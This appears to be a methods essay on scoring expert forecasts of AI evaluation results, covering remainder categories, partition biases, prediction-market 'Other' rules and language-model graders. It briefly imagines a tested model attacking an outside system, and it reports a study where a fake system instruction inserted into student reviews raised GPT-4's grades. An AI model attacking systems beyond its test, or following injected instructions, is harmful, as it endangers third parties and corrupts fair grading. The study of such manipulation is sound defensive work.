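The protocol rewards experts for reporting what they expect to learn. Under Bayes' rule, the average of an expert's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is, must equal their current belief. An expert who says 0.30 now but expects the transcript either to raise this to 0.50 or to leave it unchanged should already be above 0.30. The organisers can check for such inconsistencies and ask the expert to revise the numbers before locking them.

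Experts do not have to interpret the transcripts correctly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that anyone whose later choices match their earlier plans behaves like a Bayesian who may be mistaken about what the evidence means. So an expert who wrongly thinks that long transcripts indicate a capable model can still report honestly, as long as they foresee how they will react to a long one.

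People may find that difficult. In experiments by Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024), people departed significantly from Bayes' rule when thinking through hypothetical evidence, partly because they treated evidence as less informative when it was hypothetical. If experts do the same with transcripts they have not yet read, they will underestimate how much they will learn, even if they report honestly. In the illustration, this could lead the developer to pay for tighter security before a review that would probably have shown it to be unnecessary. The organisers can check for this bias after several reviews, though not after one, by comparing how far experts' forecasts moved with how far the experts had expected them to move.

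### Explaining the protocol

Chambers and Lambert point out that experts only have to state their beliefs and accept that the organisers will choose the best deals for them. To keep reporting simple, an expert could give the chance that their later forecast will fall into each of five ranges, or use sliders to adjust the shape of a curve, instead of listing exact probabilities.

The expert has to trust the organisers to choose well, because the expert sees neither the draws nor the choices until the end. Organisers can remove the randomness by paying the average over all possible draws, but the formula then contains several integrals, and few experts could check it. Experts who do work out the incentives will see how small the penalties are and may start to hedge, as participants did under a much simpler rule in the experiments by Danz and colleagues.

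We don't know whether experts would do any better with this protocol. Chambers and Lambert's *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* appeared in *Econometrica* almost six years ago, in 2021, but there does not seem to be a published laboratory trial of the protocol, let alone one on an AI evaluation. A first trial could use transcripts from an old evaluation whose result the experts do not know. One group would report second-order beliefs under the four-step protocol, a second would state the smallest sum they would accept for their later forecast, and a third would describe what they expected to learn without being paid for the answer. Until someone runs such a trial, the unpaid question seems the best choice for most evaluations, alongside paid forecasts of the result before and after the reading.

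## Scoring when a result may be one that nobody listed

The scoring rules and the protocol for second-order beliefs all need a complete list of possible results. Organisers cannot write one for an open question, such as what the evaluators will report as the main reason for the model's failures in the 40-task test. They can complete the list by adding a remainder category, an option that covers everything they have not named. Suppose an expert gives these probabilities:

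- 0.4 to tool errors
- 0.3 to budget exhausted, meaning that the model uses up its allotted tokens
- 0.1 to refusal
- 0.2 to something else

The four groups do not overlap and cover every possible answer, so the proofs of strict properness still hold. If the evaluators report that the model mistook a decoy server for its target, the answer belongs to "something else". The expert then scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 under the logarithmic rule and −0.90 under the quadratic rule. The organisers can score this answer without having thought of decoy servers beforehand, as long as they recognise that it is not one of the three named reasons.

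### What the remainder category does not reveal

The score gives experts a reason to report the total probability of "something else" honestly, but it doesn't show what they think that group contains. Suppose two experts submit the same forecast, with 0.20 on "something else". One may assign 0.18 of that to a specific result, such as the model losing track of long plans, while the other may have nothing in mind and just expect to be surprised. They receive the same score whatever happens, although a developer could test the first expert's idea before the evaluation. To learn what the experts have in mind, organisers have to let them name possible results themselves, which creates other scoring problems.

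The "something else" category also groups trivial surprises with alarming ones. It would include both a power cut and a model that used its budget to attack a company outside the test. Organisers can separate these without listing every possibility by dividing the category according to a property that reviewers can check. For example, they could ask for one probability for an unlisted reason confined to the test environment and another for an unlisted reason involving an outside system.

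Experts also have to predict how reviewers will use the "something else" label. Because "something else" is an unsatisfying finding, reviewers may stretch "tool errors" to cover the decoy server. An expert who foresees this can improve their expected score by moving some probability from "something else" to "tool errors", even if they expect the true cause to be one that nobody listed. Written definitions with examples of what each group excludes make reviewers less likely to stretch a group this way.

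### Changing the list after the forecasts are in

Once the organisers know the answer, they may think it unfair that an expert loses points for the probability given to "something else" when a named reason occurred. They might then delete that remainder category and scale up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the expert gave 0.4 to tool errors and 0.2 to "something else", and the reason turned out to be tool errors, the 0.4 would become 0.5.

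If a named reason occurs, the organisers delete the probability on "something else" and rescale the others to sum to one. An expert who expects this will put almost all their probability on "something else", because they score nearly full marks if an unlisted reason occurs, and the exaggeration doesn't lower their score if a named one does.

Other changes do different amounts of damage. The table gives the best report for an expert who believes that "something else" has a probability of 0.2 and knows what the organisers will do.

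| What the organisers do once they know the answer | Best report, logarithmic | Best report, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original four groups | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| If the reason is unlisted, split "something else" into two groups and give each half the expert's probability | 0.20 | 0.135 |
| If the reason is unlisted, cancel the question; otherwise delete "something else" and rescale | Any value below 1 | Any value below 1 |
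| If the reason is unlisted, keep the four groups; otherwise delete "something else" and rescale | As near 1 as the rules allow | As near 1 as the rules allow |

The logarithmic rule remains incentive-compatible under the even split because halving a probability lowers its logarithm by ln 2, whatever the expert reported. Under the quadratic rule, the split reduces the reward for probability placed on "something else", so the expert places less there.

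Experts also have a reason to misreport if they can influence how the organisers redraw the list. Suppose the organisers announce that they will merge "refusal" into "something else" if the experts' average forecast for refusal is below 0.05. Under the logarithmic rule, merging two groups can only raise an expert's score, because the merged group has a higher probability than either part. An expert who believes the probabilities are 0.1 for refusal and 0.2 for "something else" may therefore report 0.04 and 0.26 if doing so could bring the average below 0.05. If the organisers then merge the groups, the expert has 0.3 on the merged group either way, so the false report does not lower their score, and the merger raises their expected score by 0.19.

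An expert who helps to classify the result can influence it even more directly. If they could get half of all unlisted reasons recorded as tool errors, their best forecast would be 0.5 for tool errors and 0.1 for "something else". Even an expert who hasn't planned this can gain from a borderline case. When a model repeats a faulty command until its tokens run out, the expert in the example scores 0.29 more if the reviewers call this a tool error than if they call it an exhausted budget.

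Organisers can avoid these problems by always scoring the locked forecast on the original groups. To add a reason during the test, they can split "something else" by asking experts how likely the new reason is, given that the answer is outside the original list. Under the logarithmic rule, the scores for the original forecast and this conditional forecast add up to the score for the finer forecast, just as they do for a milestone and the final result. An expert who originally gave 0.2 to "something else" and now gives half of that to losing track of plans would score ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.1 if that turned out to be the reason.

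Adding a reason in the middle of a test also gives away information. If the organisers add "attacked an outside system", experts will guess that something like that has happened. The organisers should therefore put a new time stamp on answers given after the announcement and compare them only with each other.

### "Other" in two prediction markets

Prediction markets face the same problem. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if a particular outcome occurs, so people often read a share's price as the probability of that outcome. In a market on an election, new candidates can enter after trading has begun, and the market's rules have to specify what happens to people who already hold shares in "Other".

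Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes a design with named outcomes, "Other", and placeholders such as "Person A" that have no meaning at first. When a new candidate appears, the site assigns a placeholder to that person, which narrows the definition of "Other". "Other" wins only if the correct outcome still has no name when the market settles.

Suppose traders in a market like this think there is a 0.20 chance that the answer is missing from today's list and, if it is missing, a 0.75 chance that the site will name it before the market settles. A share in "Other" is then worth $0.05, and the unassigned placeholders are together worth $0.15. Someone who took the price of "Other" as the probability of an unlisted answer would underestimate it by a factor of four. In principle, adding the prices of the placeholders would correct this, but Polymarket doesn't display placeholders until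 they have names and tells traders to ignore them until then. It also advises against trading "Other" directly, because its definition changes.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana, protects existing shareholders instead. One version of *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, the file in its code that adds answers to a question, sets out what they receive when only one answer can win:

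- Holders of YES shares in "Other" keep them and gain the same number of YES shares in the new answer.
- Holders of NO shares in "Other" exchange them for the same number of YES shares in every answer that was already on the list.

If another user added "lost track of its plan", a trader with 100 YES shares in "something else" would therefore also hold 100 YES shares in the new answer. Only one of the two can win, so the trader still receives 100 mana if the correct answer was not on the original list and nothing otherwise. A trader with 100 NO shares in "something else" had bet that the correct answer was on the original list. After the exchange, they hold 100 YES shares in each of tool errors, budget exhausted and refusal, which is the same bet.

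The price a trader pays for "Other" on Manifold can therefore reflect the probability, at the time of purchase, that the result is one nobody has listed. Once someone adds an answer, "Other" covers fewer possible results, and anyone who wants to follow the original set has to add the prices of all the answers since split from "Other" to its current price. The code also cancels standing offers to trade "Other" at a set price, because people made those offers under the old definition.

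Prices immediately after an answer is added may not reflect anyone's forecast. Manifold's software keeps a pool of YES and NO shares for each answer, and the answer's price is the fraction of those shares that are NO. Suppose that the pool for "Other" has 400 YES and 100 NO shares, so its price is 0.20, and that adding an answer costs 25 mana. The software would start the new answer at about 0.07 and leave "Other" at 0.20. The prices would then sum to 1.07, so the software would bet against all the answers until the total returned to 1. It computes the starting price of 0.07 from the fee and the shares in the pool, before anyone has judged how likely the new answer is.

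Organisers of an expert panel should follow Manifold and let old forecasts keep their original meaning. They don't need the share conversions, because scoring each locked forecast on the original groups has the same effect.

### How people judge what is missing from a list

Even an expert who reports honestly may misjudge how much a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw a version with only three named branches and "other". All participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

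People who saw the full diagram gave the starting system, the ignition system, mischief and "other" a combined share of 0.468. Those who saw a version without the first three should have given about that much to "other", which now covered problems from the missing branches, but they gave it 0.140 (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share consistent with the full diagram |
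|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| College students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half the consistent share, while the students who saw the same diagram gave it less than a third. Only 29 mechanics took part, each seeing one version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

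Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that describing the same event in more detail usually makes it seem more likely. In their model, each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

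where s stands for support. Naming the parts of A tends to increase its support, either because people had forgotten some of them or because a named possibility attracts more attention.

In the failure question, suppose the expert's support for the three named reasons is 4, 3 and 1, and the support for "something else" is 2. The expert then gives "something else" a probability of 2/10, or 0.20. If the organisers list some of the reasons that "something else" covers, the total support for everything it covers might rise from 2 to 4. The overall total is then 12, and the same group gets a probability of 4/12, or 0.33, although the expert has learned nothing about the model.

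Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among 59 hospital doctors. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and estimated the probability of various diagnoses. When the list named only gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, they gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. When it also named appendicitis and two other conditions, they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

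Longer lists can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case of fever and headache and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also mentioned four others. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors also judged a hypothesis about a client to be more than twice as likely when it was divided into four hypotheses that were together equivalent to it.

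In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that the bias also arises because people start by giving every item on a list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a weighted mixture of equal shares and a person's real support for an event.

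Suppose an expert would give "something else" a probability of 0.35 after careful thought, but in practice gives 30% weight to an equal split among the listed groups. With four groups, they would report 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.32. If the organisers named seven more reasons that the expert considered practically impossible, the list would have 11 groups and the report would fall to 0.27.

Equal shares cannot fully explain the students' answers about the car. Four of the full diagram's seven branches covered problems that the short diagram left to one of its four branches. Someone who relied entirely on equal shares would have reduced their total for those problems from 4/7 to 1/4, a fall of 0.32. The students' totals fell by 0.33 and 0.38. Fox and Clemen found that the earlier explanations could not fully account for their results either. Both causes are probably at work, along with unclear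 categories. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, concluded that people underestimate "all other" partly because missing causes do not come to mind and partly because they are unsure which causes belong there.

The evidence for equal shares is good but not uniform. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 people online to replicate four parts of a related 2003 study. In one part, participants estimated either the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, or the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The replication was mostly successful, but with weaker effects than in the original. One of the questions and an experiment that used bets instead of estimates did not consistently support the effect.

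Strictly proper payments do not remove these biases, because the experts believe the numbers they report. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking up broad categories so that people compare possibilities described in similar detail. For the failure question, organisers who divide "tool errors" into five types should therefore put similar effort into naming what "something else" might include.

Naming more possibilities can also push estimates too high. When 52 doctors each judged one of four prognoses for a heart patient, their average probabilities for the four added up to 164%, and each average was above the published frequency. Organisers could give half the experts a short list and half a long one, then compare the probability the first half gives to anything not on the short list with the total the second half gives to the same possibilities. If the two differ as much as the doctors'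 50% and 69%, a developer should not rely on either figure alone.

### A benchmark from past surprises

Records of earlier tests offer a check that doesn't depend on what an expert happens to think of. Suppose organisers review 20 past tests, each with one main reason for failure. In 13 of them, the reason was tool errors, an exhausted budget or refusal, each of which came up several times. Each of the other seven had a surprising reason that appeared in no other test.

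The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next test will have a reason that none of the 20 had. It divides the number of reasons seen exactly once by the number of tests, giving 7/20 = 0.35. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

If we remove each of the 20 tests in turn and check whether its reason appears among the other 19, we find no match in exactly seven cases, or 35%. The 21st test should be in nearly the same position, so the chance that its reason is new should be about 35%.

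If the organisers added all seven surprises to the list, it would name ten reasons and look much more complete, but the estimated probability of a reason not on it would still be 0.35. If they left the seven off, the probability of "something else" should be at least as high, because they could also recur. Either way, the expert's 0.2 looks low, and the organisers can ask the expert why the coming test should be less surprising than the last 20.

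The estimate assumes that the tests are independent draws from an unchanging mix of possible reasons for failure. A new model or new scaffolding may fail in ways that no earlier model could, which would make the estimate too low. Tests that share the same software may also share the same problems, so 20 of them may provide much less information than 20 unrelated tests.

The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers classify failures. If they counted two of the seven surprises as the same problem, that problem would have occurred twice, leaving five that occurred once, and the estimate would fall to 0.25. If they described every failure in so much detail that no two matched, it would rise to 1. Organisers should therefore use the same definitions for the past tests and the new one. With 20 tests the estimate is rough in any case, and it doesn't indicate whether the next surprise will be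 harmless or serious.

### When an expert discovers a new possibility

When an expert hears of a reason they had never considered, they have to move some probability to it from elsewhere. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory of this change called "reverse Bayesianism". In their theory, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility scales down the probabilities of the old ones and keeps their ratios the same. This is the reverse of what a person does under Bayes' rule after ruling out a possibility, which is to scale up the rest while keeping their ratios the same.

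In the original theory, people don't suspect that anything is missing from their list. Karni and Vierø later extended it to people who know their list is incomplete, such as an expert who gives 0.2 to "something else". Suppose this expert learns that the test contains decoy servers and gives 0.12 to the model being misled by one. They might take all of it from "something else", which would fall to 0.08, and leave the three named reasons at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Or they might conclude that they know less about the test than they had thought and keep "something else" at 0.2, in which case the named reasons would fall to 0.34, 0.255 and 0.085.

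The ratios between the named reasons are 4 to 3 to 1 in both cases, so both responses fit the theory. Organisers therefore cannot work out an expert's new forecast from the old one, even if the expert follows the theory exactly. Subtracting 0.12 from "something else" on the expert's behalf would be right in only one of the two cases.

The ratios may change if the discovery is also evidence about the old possibilities. An expert who learns about the decoys might expect the model to waste tokens on them, and so raise the probability of an exhausted budget relative to a refusal. In that case, the organisers have to ask for a new forecast.

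### Experts who can give only a range

An expert who cannot imagine what might be missing may be unwilling to give "something else" a single probability, and might say only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Statisticians call this an imprecise forecast. Rewarding experts for reporting such ranges honestly would be useful.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that an ordinary scoring rule cannot give forecasters an incentive to report a range of probabilities honestly. They call a rule proper if an honest range scores at least as well on average as any other report, whichever probability in the range is right. Only a rule that gives every report the same score meets this condition, so no ordinary rule is strictly proper. Several earlier papers had reached similar conclusions.

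For a yes-or-no question, the graph that explains ordinary proper rules, with a straight line for each report, also shows why. An expert who knows nothing has a range from 0 to 1, so the line for that range must be at least as high as every other line everywhere on the graph. But an expert who is sure that the probability is 0.2 must do at least as well by reporting 0.2 as by reporting the full range. The line for 0.2 must therefore meet the line for the full range at 0.2 without rising above it anywhere. Two straight lines that meet strictly between 0 and 1 without crossing must be the same line. The same argument applies to every report short of complete certainty, so all of these reports must earn the same payments.

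An expert with a range of probabilities has no single expected score to maximise. Singh and colleagues therefore involve the forecast's user, here the developer. The developer could tell the expert how it turns a range into a decision, for instance by preparing for the worst case, and pay the expert according to how well the decision turns out. But if the developer always acts on the upper end, an expert whose range is 0.1 to 0.4 can report 0.4 alone and earn the same amount.

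Their solution is to choose the method at random after the expert has reported. Suppose the developer announces that it will draw a random weight between 0 and 1, use it to average the two ends of the range, and score the result with the quadratic rule. If the weight on the lower end is 0.5, the expert's range of 0.1 to 0.4 becomes 0.25. If the weight is 0.9, it becomes 0.13. A false range of 0.2 to 0.3 would also give 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, but 0.21 for a weight of 0.9. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best under such a scheme if every weight has some chance of coming up and the developer has a single best action for every probability.

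The penalty for misreporting a range is again small. With a maximum payment of $500, an expert who reports 0.2 to 0.3 instead of a true range of 0.1 to 0.4 expects to lose about $1.67. The proof also assumes that experts use the randomly drawn weight when they work out their expected payment. An expert who uses the midpoint, 0.25, instead does best by reporting 0.25 alone, so the developer does not learn how wide the range was.

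Asking experts for ranges does not remove the influence of the list, either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the upper and lower probabilities that untrained people gave depended on how the researchers had divided up the possibilities. For most evaluations, organisers could pay for a single probability for "something else", then ask without payment for a range and what information would narrow it.

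## Letting experts describe possible results in their own words

Organisers can let experts add their own reasons to the three named ones and give each a probability, to learn what they have in mind when they put probability on "something else". The organisers then have to decide whether an expert's words describe what the evaluators found, and how to compare experts who added different reasons.

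### From sealed descriptions to a score

Nobody appears to have tried the following procedure on an AI evaluation, but it needs no new theory.

1. Each expert describes possible reasons for failure, precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether each one occurred, and gives each a probability. The rest stays on "something else".
2. The organisers ask experts to rewrite any of their own descriptions that overlap, then seal the forecasts.
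3. Before the test, an editor who cannot see names or probabilities merges duplicates, such as "misled by a decoy server" and "attacks a fake target".
4. The evaluators run the test and write down the main reason for failure without having read the descriptions.
5. A judge marks every description that covers this reason, again without seeing names or probabilities. A second judge does the same, and a third settles disagreements.
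6. The organisers unseal the forecasts and score them.

A judge who knew which expert wrote each description might read a friend's generously. Hiding the probabilities matters too, because a judge who saw that an expert had given 0.6 to a borderline description would know how much the decision affected that expert's score.

Merging protects experts who express the same idea in different words. If the editor left the two descriptions of the decoy separate, a tired judge might mark only the one closest to the evaluators' wording.

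### When naming the right reason lowers the score

Suppose the main reason was a decoy server. One expert named this and gave it a probability of 0.05, while another named no extra reasons and left 0.2 on "something else". Under the logarithmic rule, the first scores ln 0.05 = −3.00 and the second scores ln 0.2 = −1.61. The expert who foresaw the problem scores lower because the other's 0.2 covers every unlisted reason.

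An expert who expects naming a new reason to lower their score will keep it to themselves. If they believe that a decoy has a probability of 0.05 and other unlisted reasons have a combined probability of 0.15, naming the decoy lowers their expected score by 0.11. They score ln 0.05 if the decoy occurs and ln 0.15 if another unlisted reason does, instead of ln 0.2 in either case.

Organisers can fix this by setting a baseline before the test and using it to divide up the probability each expert left for unlisted reasons. If the baseline assigns 0.05 of that probability to decoys, the second expert gets credit for 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

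| Forecast | Score without a baseline | Score with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Named the decoy at 0.05 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |
| Left 0.2 on "something else" | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 |

For the expert who believes 0.05, naming the decoy now raises the expected score by 0.045. This calculation divides their other 0.15 among the remaining unlisted reasons in proportion to those reasons' shares. Naming a reason helps whenever the expert's probability for it differs from the one the baseline would assign, even if it is lower, and makes no difference if the two are equal.

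The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the reason that occurred, so the organisers don't need a complete list of possible reasons. They need only the probability the baseline gives to that reason and to each reason the expert named.

The organisers can also report how far each expert beat the baseline. If the baseline forecast gives decoys a probability of 0.01, the expert who named them and gave them 0.05 beats it by ln 5 = 1.61, and the expert who left 0.2 unnamed gets 0. Subtracting the baseline's score leaves the incentives unchanged.

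### Setting a baseline for reasons nobody has listed

The simplest baseline gives every unlisted reason the same share of the leftover probability, say 0.05, but this can again penalize experts for naming reasons. Suppose an expert thinks that 50 unlisted reasons are equally likely and have a total probability of 0.2, or 0.004 each. Whichever one occurs, they get credit for 0.004 if they named all 50, but 0.01 (0.05 × 0.2) if they named none. The baseline is too high because its 50 shares add up to 2.5 instead of 1.

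Organisers could avoid this by having a language model write 1,000 possible reasons before the test, replacing any that belong to the three named groups. They would seal the list and later count how many entries match the reason the evaluators report. If 50 do, that reason's share is 0.05. The shares cannot add up to more than 1 as long as each entry counts towards only one reason. A reason that matches no entry would need a small minimum share, such as 0.001, to avoid a score of minus infinity. This minimum slightly over-credits experts who leave that reason unnamed.

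The list could also come from records of past tests or from people outside the panel, although few people would write 1,000 reasons. Neither the developer nor the experts should control it. An expert who planned to name decoys could remove them from the list. This would not change that expert's score for a decoy, but it would lower the scores of everyone who had not named one. The organisers should also keep the list sealed until the experts have submitted their forecasts, because seeing a list of possibilities can change the probabilities people assign. Experts don't need to see it, since naming reasons honestly is at least as good as staying silent under any baseline whose shares add up to 1.

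### Vague and overlapping descriptions

An expert could write "the model makes a poor decision", give it a probability of 0.6 and expect it to match almost any finding. If the model fell for a decoy and this description received full credit, the expert would score ln 0.6 = −0.51, far higher than an expert who predicted specifically that the model would fall for it.

The baseline can also correct for this. If 500 of the 1,000 sealed reasons are poor decisions and 50 of those 500 involve decoys, decoys make up a tenth of the vague description, and the expert gets credit for 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The same rule applies to "something else", which is the vaguest description of all.

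Overlapping descriptions cause a different problem. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.5 each to "the model misreads its surroundings" and "the model wastes its tokens". A model that spends all its tokens on a decoy does both. If the organisers add the two probabilities, the expert gets a perfect score without having predicted a decoy. Experts therefore have to remove overlaps before the organisers seal the forecasts, and the judge has to look only for the main reason.

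A market on Manifold, the play-money site, had both problems in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Traders bet on why he was dismissed and could add their own answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), they didn't always check whether an answer already existed, and some added answers that differed only slightly, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The resulting prices were almost impossible to interpret.

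The market later stabilized, but its leading answers still gave essentially the same explanation, that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members in order to remove one of them, Helen Toner. The only exception was an answer that the reason would never be known. Traders seemed fairly sure of the shared explanation, but no single price showed how sure they were.

Adding the prices would not have helped, because the market's creator had promised to accept every true answer, and the prices don't show how much the answers overlap. Suppose three versions of a story have prices of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The story's probability is about 0.40 if the versions differ only slightly in wording and are always true together, but it could be as high as 1 if only one of them can be true.

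Accepting every true answer also encouraged vague answers. Someone proposed that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", which was the board's own public explanation and gave traders no new information. The creator disqualified it, which may have been sensible, but experts with money at stake would want a rule against such answers in writing beforehand.

A second market on the same question used mutually exclusive answers, and its prices clearly favoured the attempt to remove a board member. As Astral Codex Ten understood the rules, the market's creator could also split the credit between answers, for example 90% to that explanation and 10% to another. The drawback of a fixed list is that the true explanation may end up under "Other" as news emerges.

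Split credit would suit evaluations in which a model fails for several reasons. If the evaluators attribute 70% of the failures to tool errors and 30% to an exhausted budget, the organisers can weight the two logarithmic scores by 0.7 and 0.3. Experts then maximise their expected score by reporting the average share they expect each reason to get. However, an expert who is certain of a 70–30 split will give the same report as one who sees a 70% chance that tool errors explain every failure and a 30% chance that the exhausted budget does.

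### Asking for a single best guess

Organisers could avoid most of the merging by asking for only one answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they trained language models on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, without listing candidates. The model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one.

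If the forecaster believes that the guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The forecaster therefore does best by choosing the answer they think most likely and reporting its probability honestly.

The rule is not strictly proper for a full belief, because the same report can maximize the expected scores of forecasters with very different beliefs. Suppose two experts both give tool errors a probability of 0.4. One gives 0.35 to an attack on an outside system, while the other gives that 0.01 and spreads the rest over harmless reasons. Both submit "tool errors, 0.4", so a developer would not learn that one of them is seriously worried. The rule comes from applying the quadratic rule and assuming that every answer except the guess has a probability of zero, which Chandak and colleagues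 acknowledge in a footnote is technically incorrect.

The rule also gives little reward for unlikely guesses, since an answer with a probability of 0.05 has an expected score of only 0.0025. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding one point for every correct answer reduced that share to about 4% and improved accuracy. The extra point does not depend on q, so the best report is still q = p, but the expected reward for the 0.05 guess rises from 0.0025 to 0.0525. Training on accuracy alone produced average scores below zero, which is worse than always reporting q = 0.

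Chandak and colleagues' final model had 8 billion parameters. On 302 test questions about events from May to August 2025, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times as large, although some other models gave more correct answers. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the truth. Two such judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them accurate at least 95% of the time. But the answers were usually one to three words long, and about 65% of those in the training data were people or places. Explanations of why a model failed are much harder to match, and the researchers left out longer forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

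Small changes to a single-guess rule can reward experts for naming answers they think are wrong. The forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) also records one answer and a confidence, q, but if the answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong, its logarithmic score uses 1 − q, as if all the remaining probability had been on the right answer. A forecaster who picks an answer they think has a 0.4 probability of being right, and reports that honestly, expects a score of −0.67. Picking an answer they think has a 0.01 probability, and reporting that honestly, raises the expected score to −0.06. The benchmark measures accuracy separately, which would reveal this strategy, but organisers who paid experts by the logarithmic score alone would reward it.

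Chandak and colleagues suggest that forecasters should ideally report every guess they consider possible. The quadratic rule can score such a list without a baseline. The score is twice the probability the expert gave to the true reason (zero if they did not name it), minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they listed. Each guess reported with its honest probability p adds p² to the expected score, so naming another reason never lowers it. But with a maximum payment of $500, naming the decoy at 0.05 adds only about $0.60 on average, compared with about $5 under the logarithmic rule with the baseline. The quadratic rule would still reward vague descriptions, because one guess with a probability of 0.2 earns more on average than two with 0.1 each.

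### Language models as judges of written forecasts

Written forecasts often include details beyond a number and a reason, such as how the model being evaluated will approach the test and where it will get stuck. Organisers may want to reward that reasoning, and the easiest way is to give a language model the expert's text and the evaluators' report and ask it for a grade.

Experts can manipulate such grades. In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) had GPT-4 compare students' reviews of each other's homework with the instructor's reviews. They then added a fake system instruction to each student review, asking for a slightly higher grade. The average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.10 to 0.14 in three classes, even though they had warned GPT-4 about such tricks in the prompt.

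Their own method uses the language model only to read the texts and a formula to score them. The model first reduces the instructor's reviews of an assignment to a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it records whether each instructor review agrees, disagrees or does not mention it. The method uses the frequency of agreement as the starting probability, or prior. The model then reads the student's review in the same way, and a proper scoring rule compares it with the instructor's review of the same homework.

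Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if the language model reads students' texts perfectly and students either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the prior. Even if the model misreads texts, a student who has not looked at the homework cannot expect a higher score than "I don't know" would get. Lu, Wu and colleagues (*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, 2025) add that honesty is still the best strategy for students with such all-or-nothing knowledge if the model misreads their position on each point less than half the time.

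Experts who forecast a test usually know something about the likely result without being certain of it. Suppose that in past evaluations, 20% of reports said that the model fell for a decoy. Under the V-shaped rule for text, predicting a decoy scores 1 if it happens and 0.375 if it doesn't, while "I don't know" always scores 0.5. An expert who believes the probability is 0.35 expects 0.59 from an unqualified prediction, so they do best by writing that the model will fall for a decoy. The organisers would then have a confident text from an expert who thinks the prediction is probably wrong. They can avoid this by asking for a probability next to each claim and scoring the probabilities instead of the text. Scoring text this way also requires several reports on similar tests to calculate the priors, and a new type of evaluation has none.

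The students' overall course grades provided a check on the method. The version that Wu and Hartline found most consistent had rank correlations with these grades of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59 in the three classes, compared with 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47 for the instructor's grades for the reviews. But the classes had only 12 to 24 students, and correlations for the other three versions ranged from 0.23 to 0.77. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also greatly reduced agreement with the instructor's grades.

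A proper rule can still reward things the organisers do not care about. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore chose the proper rule whose scores came closest to the instructor's grades, which raised the correlation for individual reviews from 0.29 to 0.72. The fitted rule gave little weight to clarity and more to whether the solution was correct. Organisers could do the same with grades from safety specialists if they had enough graded forecasts.

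If there is no report to compare a forecast with, organisers can compare it with another expert's text, an approach called peer prediction. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a language model to score a review by how probable it makes a second person's review. In one version, the model is also given a summary of the item under review, so a reviewer gains nothing by repeating the summary. For a forecast, the public description of the test could serve as this summary, much as the baseline removes credit for stating obvious reasons.

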